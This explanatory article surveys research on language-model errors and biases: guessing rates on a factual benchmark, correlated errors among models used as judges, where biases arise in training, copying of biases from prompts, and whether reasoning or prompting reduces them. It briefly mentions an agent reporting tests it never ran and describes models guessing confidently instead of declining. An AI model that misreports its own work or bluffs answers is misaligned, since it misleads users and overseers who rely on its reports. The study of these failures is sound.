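Post-training can teach a model to decline to answer, but scoring can encourage it to guess. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of guessing correctly, and declining scores zero. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer scores zero, guessing scores 0.2 points on average, so the model does better by guessing. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing loses 0.6 points on average (0.2 − 0.8), so the model should decline.

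Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* takes off points for wrong answers but not for declining. It asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and also reports a "hallucination rate", which is more simply a guessing rate:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*). In November, it measured 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

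GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing rate of 59 per cent covers only the questions it did not get right, so it does not mean that 59 per cent of its answers are false. The rate leaves out lucky guesses, and it counts a confidently misremembered fact the same as a blind guess. As the table shows, a model that knows a great deal can have a high guessing rate and still give few wrong answers overall. The figures marked "about" can be worked out from the test's main score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

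| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Guessing rate | Wrong, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 4% | about 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 11% | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | 50% | about 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | about 57% | about 12 |

Fable 5.2 has the highest main score, 67, because it answers the most questions correctly. Which model is safest to rely on depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If each wrong answer cancelled three right ones instead of one, Fable 5.2 and the two Gemini models would have almost equal scores, and Opus 5.5 would score far lower.

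The guessing rate can change a lot without any change in knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that it fell from 92 per cent in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent in GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. It later rose to 59 per cent, so progress isn't steady, but the main scores have improved greatly. In November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

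An agent that reports tests it never ran is making a different mistake, since it has a record of its own work to check.

### People bluff and misread too

People do most of this too. They fill gaps in memory with plausible detail and believe the result. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", many people answer "two", although the story is about Noah. Wording can also greatly change people's choices, as it did when Tversky and Kahneman described the outcomes in their disease problem as deaths instead of lives saved.

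Models and people both make up answers and react to wording, and the difference is mostly one of degree. Nobody has given people the Artificial Analysis questions under the same rules, and some people would surely guess more than Gemini 4 Argon does. Models seem to react to a wider range of irrelevant details, such as whether an option is labelled "(A)" or "Case 1". Those labels don't direct attention to different things, as "lives saved" and "deaths" do. But survey researchers know that the order and layout of options affect people too.

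The effect of rare answers looks more like a difference in kind. Someone who can decode a shift of 13 can decode a shift of 12, perhaps more slowly. When people get such a task wrong, they usually produce a misspelt word or a gap, which lets the reader see that something has failed. GPT-4's mistakes tended towards probable text, so a failed decoding could be a fluent sentence about the apocalypse, and a reviewer who relies on visible flaws to find errors will miss it.

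Models also differ in kind from people because a company can run thousands of copies of the same model. People share biases, but no two people have the same memories and habits.

### Errors that do not cancel

A crowd can be more accurate than its members if they make different mistakes. If 15 people each have a 70 per cent chance of answering a yes–no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 95 per cent of the time. Real crowds do less well because biases such as anchoring push many people the same way, but the errors that differ from person to person still partly cancel out.

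Copies of one model have the same weights (the numbers set in training), so their answers to the same question differ only through the randomness in how each picks its words. Voting removes that randomness and leaves the answer the model tends to give. If a model has a 40 per cent chance of answering a particular yes–no question correctly, a majority of 15 copies will be right only 21 per cent of the time, so voting makes the mistake more likely.

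Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. It left out the other questions because two good models often agree simply by both being right. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

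Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies. This may be because they learn from similar text and are converging on similar answers, or because strong models miss only the trickiest questions, where one wrong option is especially plausible.

People who get an exam question wrong are also drawn to some wrong options more than others, so agreement above the 33 per cent expected by chance does not prove that models are more alike than people. But Kim and colleagues cite a direct comparison by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

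Some of the "wrong" answers that models agree on may be correct. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 tested models missed, including one where all 37 chose the same one of nine wrong options. A shared misconception could explain that agreement, but so could a mistake in the answer key.

When models make the same errors, voting among them corrects fewer mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. On questions that some models missed, those models chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model scored 90.5 per cent.

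Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, cite an estimate that nine leading models acting as judges carry only about two votes' worth of independent information. A standard formula makes this less surprising:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Nine judges count as two independent judges when ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would count as fewer than 2.3.

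Gorbett and colleagues also studied the simplest kind of check, in which two models judge the same claim and nobody looks further if both accept it. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, then

share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8 per cent of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2 per cent, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15 per cent reduces it to 6.8 per cent.

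Their results for 15 openly available models were similar. They used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families rather than the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. For someone choosing a second model to check the first, the second model's accuracy therefore matters more than whether it has a different maker.

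Some errors that models share are easy to detect because the models contradict themselves in a way that people hardly ever would. A model may accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and, when asked separately, that it is larger. If two models both do this, a program can detect the shared error by checking for contradictions, without doing any arithmetic. But if both accept only the claim that 61 is larger, each is consistent and they agree with each other, so the program misses the error.

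## Where do the biases come from?

Language models' tendency to favor common text explains why GPT-4 counted 30 letters when there were 29, but not why a model would turn down a good gamble for a smaller sure sum. The second kind of error could arise at several stages of a model's development.

Malberg and colleagues suspected that the biases come from the human writing, instructions and feedback used in training. Huang and colleagues put biases that arise from methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback in a separate category. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* adds the architecture as a possible cause. In most language models, the processing of each token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so the model processes the first option in a list without any information about the second. That could produce order effects even if the training text contained none.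 Random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, also affect the biases.

### Biases that appear after pretraining

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from examples of instructions and good responses. One test measured the certainty effect. People tend to choose a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 over a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, and the option they choose is worth more on average. But they tend to choose $3,000 for certain over an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth more on average ($3,200). The bias score is the share of answers that choose the $3,000 when it is certain, minus the share that choose it when it is not.

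The original GPT-3 scored 0.00. An instruction-tuned version scored 0.24, and a later version also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback scored 0.67. Mistral, an openly available model, went from 0.03 to 0.29 after tuning. The tuned models were also more likely to judge an argument by whether its conclusion was believable.

The low scores of the base models (the models as pretraining leaves them) suggest that tuning creates the biases, but a model also scores zero if it ignores the question. On another of the tests, the original GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was. Itzhak and colleagues therefore showed the base models a few unrelated choices first, such as one between a white and a black shirt, to teach them the format. Most still scored low, but Mistral's score rose to 0.31, about what its tuned version had scored without examples. In Mistral,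 at least, the bias was probably there before tuning, and the first test missed it.

### Swapping the training data

Properly separating the effects of pretraining and finetuning requires varying each while holding the other fixed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) did this with two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Finetuning had pushed the models in opposite directions on some biases. On one measure of belief bias, for example, T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo from 0.04 to −0.32. The models differed in both pretraining and instruction data, so either could have caused the opposite shifts.

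The researchers first measured how much chance contributes. They tuned each model three times on its own instruction data, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They then scored every copy on 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' tests. On average, bias scores varied only slightly more between copies than scores on a general-knowledge exam did, but some individual biases varied widely. The three copies of OLMo scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 on status quo bias, while their exam scores were 45, 46 and 45 per cent. The three copies of T5 scored +0.34, −0.37 and −0.51 on the endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue what one owns.

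Averaging the scores of the three copies helped somewhat. The averages correlated with the scores of the developers' own tuned versions at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. For about 60 per cent of biases, the majority direction among the copies matched the direction in the developers' version. Reports that a particular model has a particular bias are usually based on one copy, and another training run might have reversed the bias.

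The researchers then tuned each model on the other's instruction data as well, again with three seeds, which gave twelve models in four combinations of pretrained model and data. OLMo's data, Tulu-2, consists mostly of conversations with an assistant, and T5's, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks. If instruction data causes the biases, models tuned on the same data should have similar biases, but if pretraining does, the two families' biases should differ whichever data they were tuned on.

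The last step was to check which grouping fits better. Each model's 32 scores form a list, and the distance between two lists measures how different two models' biases are. A standard measure of fit, the silhouette score, is then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is a model's average distance to the others in its own group and b its average distance to those in the other group. A score of 1 would mean perfectly separate groups, and a score near 0 means groups that overlap.

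| How the models are grouped | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.25 | 1.27 |

The models' biases clearly follow pretraining more than tuning. A program that looked for two groups without any labels did no better on this score than sorting by pretrained model. When it worked from the scores for individual scenarios, it put all but two models with their own family. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining and that tuning only modifies them.

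The results support a weaker claim, that pretraining mattered more than the choice between these two instruction datasets, though much of the variation followed neither. The silhouette score of 0.104 is low, and models with the same pretraining were only about 11 per cent closer to each other than to the rest, compared with 4 per cent for models with the same instruction data. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in the text they learned from, so the experiment can't show that human writing was the source of the biases.

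A check on six Llama 2 and Mistral models tuned by other groups gave a similar result (0.096 against 0.014). But six models can be split into two sets of three in only ten ways, so chance alone would produce the best split one time in ten.

The 2023 and 2025 results are consistent if pretraining gives a model dispositions that stay hidden until tuning teaches it to answer questions. Itzhak and colleagues assume something like this, and Mistral's behaviour supports it, but they did not measure the hidden dispositions directly.

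### Later training

None of the twelve models went through reinforcement learning, which now makes up a large part of post-training. Some evidence suggests that pretraining affects this stage too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually relies on a reward model, a second model trained to predict people's ratings and then used to score the assistant's outputs. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models keep biases from the base models they start from, and that training narrows the gaps between reward models without closing them. Pretraining can therefore influence the finished assistant through both its own base model and the reward model's.

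*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tested a small model, OLMo 2 1B, for social stereotypes at three stages of post-training. Its overall score hardly changed, going from 0.591 after instruction tuning to 0.599 after training on people's preferences and 0.594 late in reinforcement learning. Both papers concern values or stereotypes, so they are only indirect evidence about errors of judgement.

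Results on the framing effect suggest a larger role for post-training. Eleven of the twelve models in the swapping experiment shifted in the human direction on framing. Kraishan, using a few items from the same set of tests, found the opposite shift in all seven of the newer models he tested. He suggests that heavy training on human preferences has weakened the human biases and then reversed some of them. If he is right, post-training can do much more than modify the biases left by pretraining. But the newer models differ from OLMo and T5 in almost every respect, and nobody has run the swapping experiment on them.

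### Faulty mimicry

A model can also pick up a bias from its prompt. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that they were worth exactly the same. In the first of four studies, the prompt also included examples of people's preferences, such as 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. They swapped the currencies in half the sessions. The models then chose between a fixed sum in one currency and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas.

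Both models favoured fixed sums in the currency that people preferred. The effect size was 0.61 (Cohen's d, where 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 large). When the fixed sum was 10, worth as much as the lottery, the model followed people's preference in 37.5 per cent of sessions, taking the sum in the popular currency and refusing it in the other. When the sum was 5, following that preference meant giving up half the money, and the model still did so in 17 per cent of sessions.

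This might be sensible, because people could have had a good reason for preferring Tenits. The second study removed that justification by reporting in the prompt that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as anyone would if the currencies were equal. Such choices reveal no preference for either currency, yet the effect was about as large (d = 0.72). In its written answers, GPT-4o inferred a preference for the currency in every session.

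Yechiam and Tarabeih call this faulty mimicry, meaning that the models copy what people did without working out why they did it. The result is weakened by the prompt, which introduced the choices with the remark that "people tend to treat them differently". That remark encourages an inference that the numbers don't support. People might have drawn the same inference, but the studies had no human participants for comparison.

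### Published research as a source of bias

The other two studies concerned loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The models could accept or refuse a coin toss that would win $6 or lose some other amount. Yechiam and Tarabeih estimated each session's loss aversion as

λ = ½ × (6 / smallest loss refused + 6 / largest loss accepted)

A model that risks $4 but refuses to risk $5 scores ½ × (6/5 + 6/4) = 1.35. A model that decides only by average payoff scores 1.10 if it refuses the even bet of $6 against $6, and 0.93 if it accepts.

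In the third study, the prompt first described an invented experiment in which people were either loss-averse or gain-seeking. In the fourth, it contained a real paper that pooled earlier studies of loss aversion. One such paper put people's λ at 1.96, and another, which Yechiam co-wrote, at 1.07.

| What the prompt contained | GPT-4o's λ | Qwen2.5's λ |
|---|---|---|
| Invented experiment, people loss-averse | 1.22 to 1.26 | 1.74 |
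| Invented experiment, people gain-seeking | 1.07 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Abstract of the paper reporting 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract of the paper reporting 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Full text of the paper reporting 1.96 | 1.52 | Not tested |
| Full text of the paper reporting 1.07 | 1.08 | Not tested |

The size of the invented experiment, 43 participants or 10,583, made no significant difference. The models were affected even though the paper reporting 1.96 treats loss aversion as a bias. Yechiam and Tarabeih warn that research on human error could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, with models acquiring the errors from descriptions of them.

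The fourth study doesn't support a claim that strong. Its prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so a model that followed the paper was partly following instructions. The study also supplied the papers in the prompt rather than through training. GPT-4o's pretraining data almost certainly included decades of writing on loss aversion, but without a paper in the prompt its λ was 1.09, which is close to no bias. Either pretraining on that writing didn't give the model the bias, or the bias didn't survive later training.

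The copying was also easy to reduce. When it answered for all the lotteries together instead of one at a time, the reported human behaviour changed GPT-4o's choices only at the even bet, where copying people loses no money on average.

### Different limits, different causes

A leading account of human bias starts from scarcity. People have limited time, memory and computing power, and a shortcut that saves these can be the best available method even if it sometimes fails. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best shortcut for a situation as the one that maximises

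expected value of the resulting decision − expected cost of the time and mental effort used

Suppose you want to win at least $5 and can choose among seven gambles. The second pays at least $5.50, so you take it without looking at the rest. If looking would have raised your expected winnings by 50 cents but taken a dollar's worth of time, you were right to stop. People don't do this calculation. In Lieder and Griffiths' account, evolution and learning have already done most of it and left people with habits that usually work well. Lieder and Griffiths think it is too early to know how close people come to the ideal, and they cite experiments on simple visual judgements in which people gathered more evidence than was worth the time.

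Models have limits too, and McCoy and colleagues recommend explaining models' errors partly by their architecture for much the same reason. But models' limits differ from people's. A model can keep many pages of text available while it answers, and it doesn't get tired, so it may make a human-like error without having the limit that explains it in people.

In the decoy effect, adding a third product that is plainly worse than one of the first two can draw people towards the one it resembles. Lieder and Griffiths cite work showing that limited attention can make an existing option more popular when another is added. GPT-4 also showed the decoy effect in Itzhak and colleagues' tests, scoring 0.38 when the decoy favoured the more expensive product. Its prompt contained only three short product descriptions, so limited attention is a less likely cause than copying what people choose or what they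 say about choosing.

Given this difference, models should resemble people where an error comes from something both share, such as the structure of the task or the limits of language, but not where it comes from a limit that only people have. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested this on six tasks that people do worse when they think in words. One task was to recognise strings of letters that follow a hidden pattern, which people often sense better than they can describe. Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o worse at this task too, cutting its accuracy from 87.5 to 64.4 per cent.

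In another task, people chose the best of four apartments after seeing 48 statements about them for four seconds each. This overloads people's memory, and those who deliberated chose worse than those who did something else before choosing. The models could refer to all the statements while they chose. Reasoning helped both Claude models tested, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 81 to 95 per cent when one apartment stood out most. The third task was to spot contradictions. The people in the original study had no training in logic, while models are trained on a lot of it, and reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of problems from 53 to 94 per cent. Two other models got slightly worse with reasoning, as people do.

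The prediction held fairly well, although Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had to adapt the tasks for models. An agent that had to recall the apartments from limited memory might have failed as people did.

GPT-4's handling of base rates fits the same pattern. It largely avoided neglecting them, perhaps because it can do a calculation that clinicians find hard. By the same reasoning, a deadline should worsen people's biases but not a model's, unless it shortens the model's reasoning. A sentence about what other people chose may change a model's answer even when it carries no information. The cause of anchoring is less clear. More time would have helped the students who anchored on their own unfinished multiplication. But in the models Kraishan tested, extra reasoning did not reliably weaken anchoring, which is evidence against a shortage of computation as the cause.

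## Do stronger models and longer reasoning remove the biases?

Stronger models no longer make some human errors. On a set of number puzzles, a late version of GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer four times in five, while ChatGPT-4 never did. But other biases persist or reverse, so we can't rely on newer models or longer reasoning to remove all human-like errors.

### A theory that predicts the mistakes

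One way to study stronger models is to look at the mistakes they still make. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, compared models' mistakes with those predicted by the erotetic (question-based) theory of reasoning. According to this theory, people treat the first thing they hear as a question with several possible answers, and the next thing as the answer. They keep the possibility that best fits the new information and drop the others, which is quick and usually works but can discard a possibility that is still open.

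In one reasoning problem, people learn that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. They then learn that Sally has a king. About 60 per cent of people say it follows that Mary has an ace. According to the theory, Sally's king matches the first possibility, so people drop the second and conclude that Mary has an ace.

But Sally could also have a king in the second possibility, where John has the queen and someone else has the jack. People can avoid the mistake by asking whether Sally might have a king there too. This splits the second possibility into one version where she has a king and one where she doesn't. Learning that she has a king rules out only the version where she doesn't, so Mary may or may not have an ace.

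The same steps often lead to correct conclusions. If an ace in your hand means you also have a king, and you have an ace, they lead you to conclude, correctly, that you have a king. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023), in *Humans in Humans Out*, therefore argue that a model could pick up human fallacies even from text that is mostly good reasoning. On their 61 problems, GPT-3 produced the predicted fallacy 18 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 34 per cent of the time. When the models only had to say whether a given conclusion followed, the rates were 18 per cent for GPT-3 and 20 per cent for GPT-4, so the increase depended on how the question was asked.

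Richardson and colleagues used a software version of the theory to generate 383 problems on which it predicts a fallacy. They gave the problems invented settings, such as an alchemist's laboratory, and asked 38 models what, if anything, followed. For each model they calculated

fallacy share = wrong answers that the theory predicts ÷ all wrong answers

This share tended to be larger for models ranked higher on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. The rank correlation was 0.360, where 1 is a perfect match. Accuracy on the problems had almost no relation to the ranking (r = 0.004).

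A correlation of 0.360 is modest, accounting for only about 13 per cent of the variation in the ranks. Richardson and colleagues also found no significant trend in how often models committed fallacies overall, so their result concerns the mix of errors and doesn't show that stronger models reason worse.

The flat accuracy is weak evidence too. Every problem was designed as a trap, and models could think for at most 2,400 tokens. The ranking is a poor measure of reasoning, because o1-mini, a reasoning model, scored about 100 points below a version of GPT-4o. Language models can solve these problems, since one got 91.7 per cent of them right, although the average was 40.6 per cent.

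Changing the order of the information gives better evidence of a human-like process than finding that models and people get the same answer wrong. People make fewer of these mistakes when they learn about Sally's king before they hear the two possibilities, because it is then harder to treat the king as an answer. Reversing the order turned half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fallacies into correct answers, and 68 per cent of GPT-4.5's. Most of the other models also improved significantly. Models react to order for other reasons too, so this does not prove that they reason as the theory describes.

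### Better beliefs, more human preferences

Bini and colleagues found that the answer depends on the type of question. They put 16 questions to 12 models released from 2022 to 2024. Ten were about beliefs, such as how likely something is, and six were about preferences, such as whether to take a gamble or wait for a larger reward.

Beliefs became more rational in larger and newer models, while preferences became less rational. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten belief questions correctly. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a newer but small model, answered five correctly, and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten. On the six preference questions, Claude 2 gave the typical human answer, which is irrational by the standard of expected utility, to one, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. Across all four companies' models, newer models gave significantly more human-like answers about preferences.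 Larger models gave significantly fewer rational answers, but their increase in human-like answers was not significant.

A belief question usually has an answer that a model can calculate, but a preference is harder to call wrong because it is often irrational only when it conflicts with another choice. For example, the four largest models always preferred a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, as most people do, and better arithmetic does not remove that preference.

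Even the improvement in beliefs had limits in a forecasting task. The models saw 40 values of a random series and had to predict later ones. People tend to overestimate how strongly each value depends on the one before, and so did the smaller models. The larger models were close to correct one step ahead but made the same mistake as people five steps ahead. Giving them the formula behind the series made their one-step forecasts worse.

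Bini and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback may have moved the models' preferences closer to people's, while more training data and computing power may have helped them find statistical regularities. The first is hard to reconcile with Kraishan's suggestion that such training has reversed some human biases. All 12 models, including the older ones, were trained with human feedback, so a change in the amount or content of that training would have to explain the difference.

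The 100 sessions per question add little data because the models usually gave the same answer in nearly all of them. The trend in preferences therefore rests on six questions, one for each bias. Size is also an imperfect measure of ability. GPT-4o, treated as the "smaller" counterpart of GPT-4, was a later model that scored slightly higher on a standard knowledge exam. None of the 12 models was a reasoning model.

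### Reasoning about gambles

When the odds and payoffs are known, reasoning models choose quite differently from people and from models built for ordinary conversation. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave pairs of gambles to 20 models and 360 people, and compared their choices with a rule of always taking the higher average payoff. The correlation with the rule was 0.86 to 1 for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and below 0.5 for leading conversational models. For people it was 0.14, probably because the researchers chose gambles on which people depart from the rule.

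Describing the gambles as gains or losses hardly affected the reasoning models, but it affected the conversational models more than it affected people. When Ge and colleagues compared versions of the same open models, training in mathematical reasoning appeared to cause the difference. The trend towards more human preferences that Bini and colleagues found therefore did not continue in these later models, at least for gambles. However, the experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, presented in many ways. All the models also chose less like a calculator when they had to infer the odds from a list of past results, although the reasoning models changed less.

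Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that thinking made several families of models more consistent. For example, a consistent model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Their detailed tests used Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. It took a gamble almost exactly when the average payoff was higher than the sure sum, and it showed little loss aversion. Yet it strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones when the average payoffs were equal, a bias that Bini and colleagues also found in older models.

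Thinking also made the model more responsive to instructions that could bias its choices. By default it reasoned its way to the highest payoff, but when Tak and colleagues prompted it to adopt even mild fear, it reasoned just as thoroughly about what a frightened person would do and refused every gamble.

### Longer thinking about business decisions

Kraishan varied the amount of thinking directly. He took 30 vignettes from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, five for each of six biases, and gave them to seven models in 12,350 calls. He set the reasoning models' thinking limits to 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, but two of these models had no option to turn thinking off.

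The models used far fewer thinking tokens than these limits suggest. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437, 575 and 620 tokens under the three higher limits, so even the highest limit produced only about a page of text. GPT-5.1 averaged about 117 tokens under all three. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit, but averaged only about 1,300 to 1,600 tokens. Kraishan therefore compared the size of each bias with the number of tokens a model actually used.

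No model's biases reliably shrank as it thought for longer. The reasoning models' answers shifted slightly more than those of their non-reasoning counterparts, by 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the uncertainty range (−0.010 to 0.074) includes zero. Raising the limit on thinking may achieve little, because a model can stop long before reaching it. The experiment can't show what would happen if a model did think for 20,000 tokens.

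The signed scores, which are positive for a shift in the human direction, show which way each bias went.

| Bias | Average signed score | Models that shifted the human way | Reliable across the five vignettes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | 7 of 7 | Yes |
| Framing | −0.34 | None | Yes |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | None | No |
| Confirmation bias | −0.14 | None | No |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.07 | None | No |
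| Availability (judging by how easily examples come to mind) | −0.04 | 1 of 7 | No |

With five vignettes per bias, one unusual vignette can greatly change an average. Only the reversal of framing is well established. The loss aversion score is the largest but very uncertain, and it may not reflect an error. Kraishan notes that a model that simply took the higher average payoff would produce the same shift, and the reasoning models did choose that way in the experiments with gambles.

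The framing result is harder to dismiss because Kraishan's experiments and those of Ge and colleagues both included GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Framing barely affected these models' choices between gambles, but it shifted their answers to the business vignettes. A likely reason is that the arithmetic is the same whether a gamble is described as a gain or a loss, so a model that does the arithmetic gives the same answer both times. Many business decisions can't be reduced to arithmetic in this way. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same models both types of question with the same amount of thinking.

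### Giving up a conclusion

In another experiment, thinking almost eliminated a bias. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, tested whether models give up a conclusion when new facts overturn it. Suppose you know that birds usually fly and that Tweety is a bird, so you conclude that Tweety flies. Then you learn that Tweety is a penguin. DERELAB, their program, generates conversations of this type about things with invented names such as "Kitylu", so a model can't rely on what it remembers about penguins. It also works out the right answer after each new fact. The researchers measured confirmation bias as

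gap = accuracy when a new fact supports the model's "yes" − accuracy when a new fact counts against it

A gap of 0 means the model handles both equally well. The table gives results for rules with exceptions, like the one about birds, and for properties that pass from a category to its members unless something blocks them.

| Model | Gap for rules with exceptions | Gap for inherited properties |
|---|---|---|
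| Qwen3-32B without thinking | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B with thinking | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5-mini (a reasoning model) | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.1 (without reasoning) | 0.94 | 0.25 |

The two Qwen3 rows compare the same model with thinking on and off, so they are good evidence that thinking can greatly reduce this bias. The GPT-5-mini results show that thinking doesn't always do so. On the rules with exceptions, GPT-5-mini correctly labelled a fact as weakening the conclusion 95 per cent of the time, but gave the right answer about the conclusion itself only 20 per cent of the time, so it apparently recognised the fact's relevance but didn't use it.

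"Confirmation bias" may be too specific a name for what the gap measures. A model that repeated its last answer would do well when a fact supported that answer and badly when a fact overturned it, so it would have a large gap without favouring any belief. The gap also depends on the order of the questions. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about a fact's effect before asking about the conclusion, Qwen3-32B's gap with thinking turned off rose from 0.67 to 0.82, and another model's rose from about zero to 0.26. They did not test people, so their results can't show whether the models cling to conclusions more than people do.

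Thinking helped much more in DERELAB, perhaps because its problems have answers that follow from the stated rules, while Kraishan's vignettes require judgement. The two experiments also used different models and measured different things as "confirmation bias", so their results do not contradict each other.

### Tests of newer models

Results for models from late 2026 are encouraging on some biases. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and some smaller models on problems involving base rates. For example, if a condition affects 1 per cent of people, and a test detects 90 per cent of those who have it but also flags 10 per cent of those who don't, a person who tests positive has an 8.3 per cent chance of having the condition. People often guess far too high on such problems, but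 the models' answers were close to correct.

The three newer models showed the reverse of hindsight bias. People who know how a story ended tend to overestimate how likely they would have thought that ending beforehand, but these models gave lower estimates when the prompt included the ending than when it did not.

To measure anchoring, Jhang asked for quantities after mentioning a number that was either one and a half times the true value or the true value divided by one and a half. The score was

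anchoring index = ln(estimate after high anchor ÷ estimate after low anchor) / ln(high anchor ÷ low anchor)

An anchoring score of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. For example, if the true value is 100, the anchors are 150 and about 67, and a model that answers 110 after the high anchor and 100 after the low one scores about 0.12. GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 had low scores when the anchor was presented as a random number, while the small Qwen3-8B scored 0.95.

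These low scores might reflect knowledge rather than resistance to anchors. Someone who knows that a bridge is 500 metres long has no reason to shift their answer towards an anchor of 750. In preliminary checks, Jhang found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash already knew many of the answers, and therefore removed their anchoring results from the main tests. Jhang also cites conflicting earlier research. Two studies found less anchoring in reasoning models, but another found that it persisted in stronger GPT models even when the prompt told them to ignore the anchor.

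### Can a better prompt help?

Changing the prompt is easier than training a new model, but its effects on bias are small or unreliable. In Kraishan's anchoring vignettes, an instruction to repeat every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five items. The average reduction was 0.015, less than a tenth of the bias, and was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

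Bini and colleagues told models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility, the standard theory of consistent choice under risk. Rational answers rose by about 4 percentage points on preference questions and 3 on belief questions. Adding a four-step guide to calculating expected utility did not help. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on human errors, with an instruction to avoid them, cut rational answers by about 29 points. This fits Yechiam and Tarabeih's finding that models copy biases they read about, even when the text calls them biases.

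A prompt can reduce one bias and make another worse. Across three models, Huang and colleagues found that debiasing instructions raised accuracy on framing questions from 17.7 to 24.3 per cent. On hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards, the same approach cut accuracy from 42.8 to 21.8 per cent.

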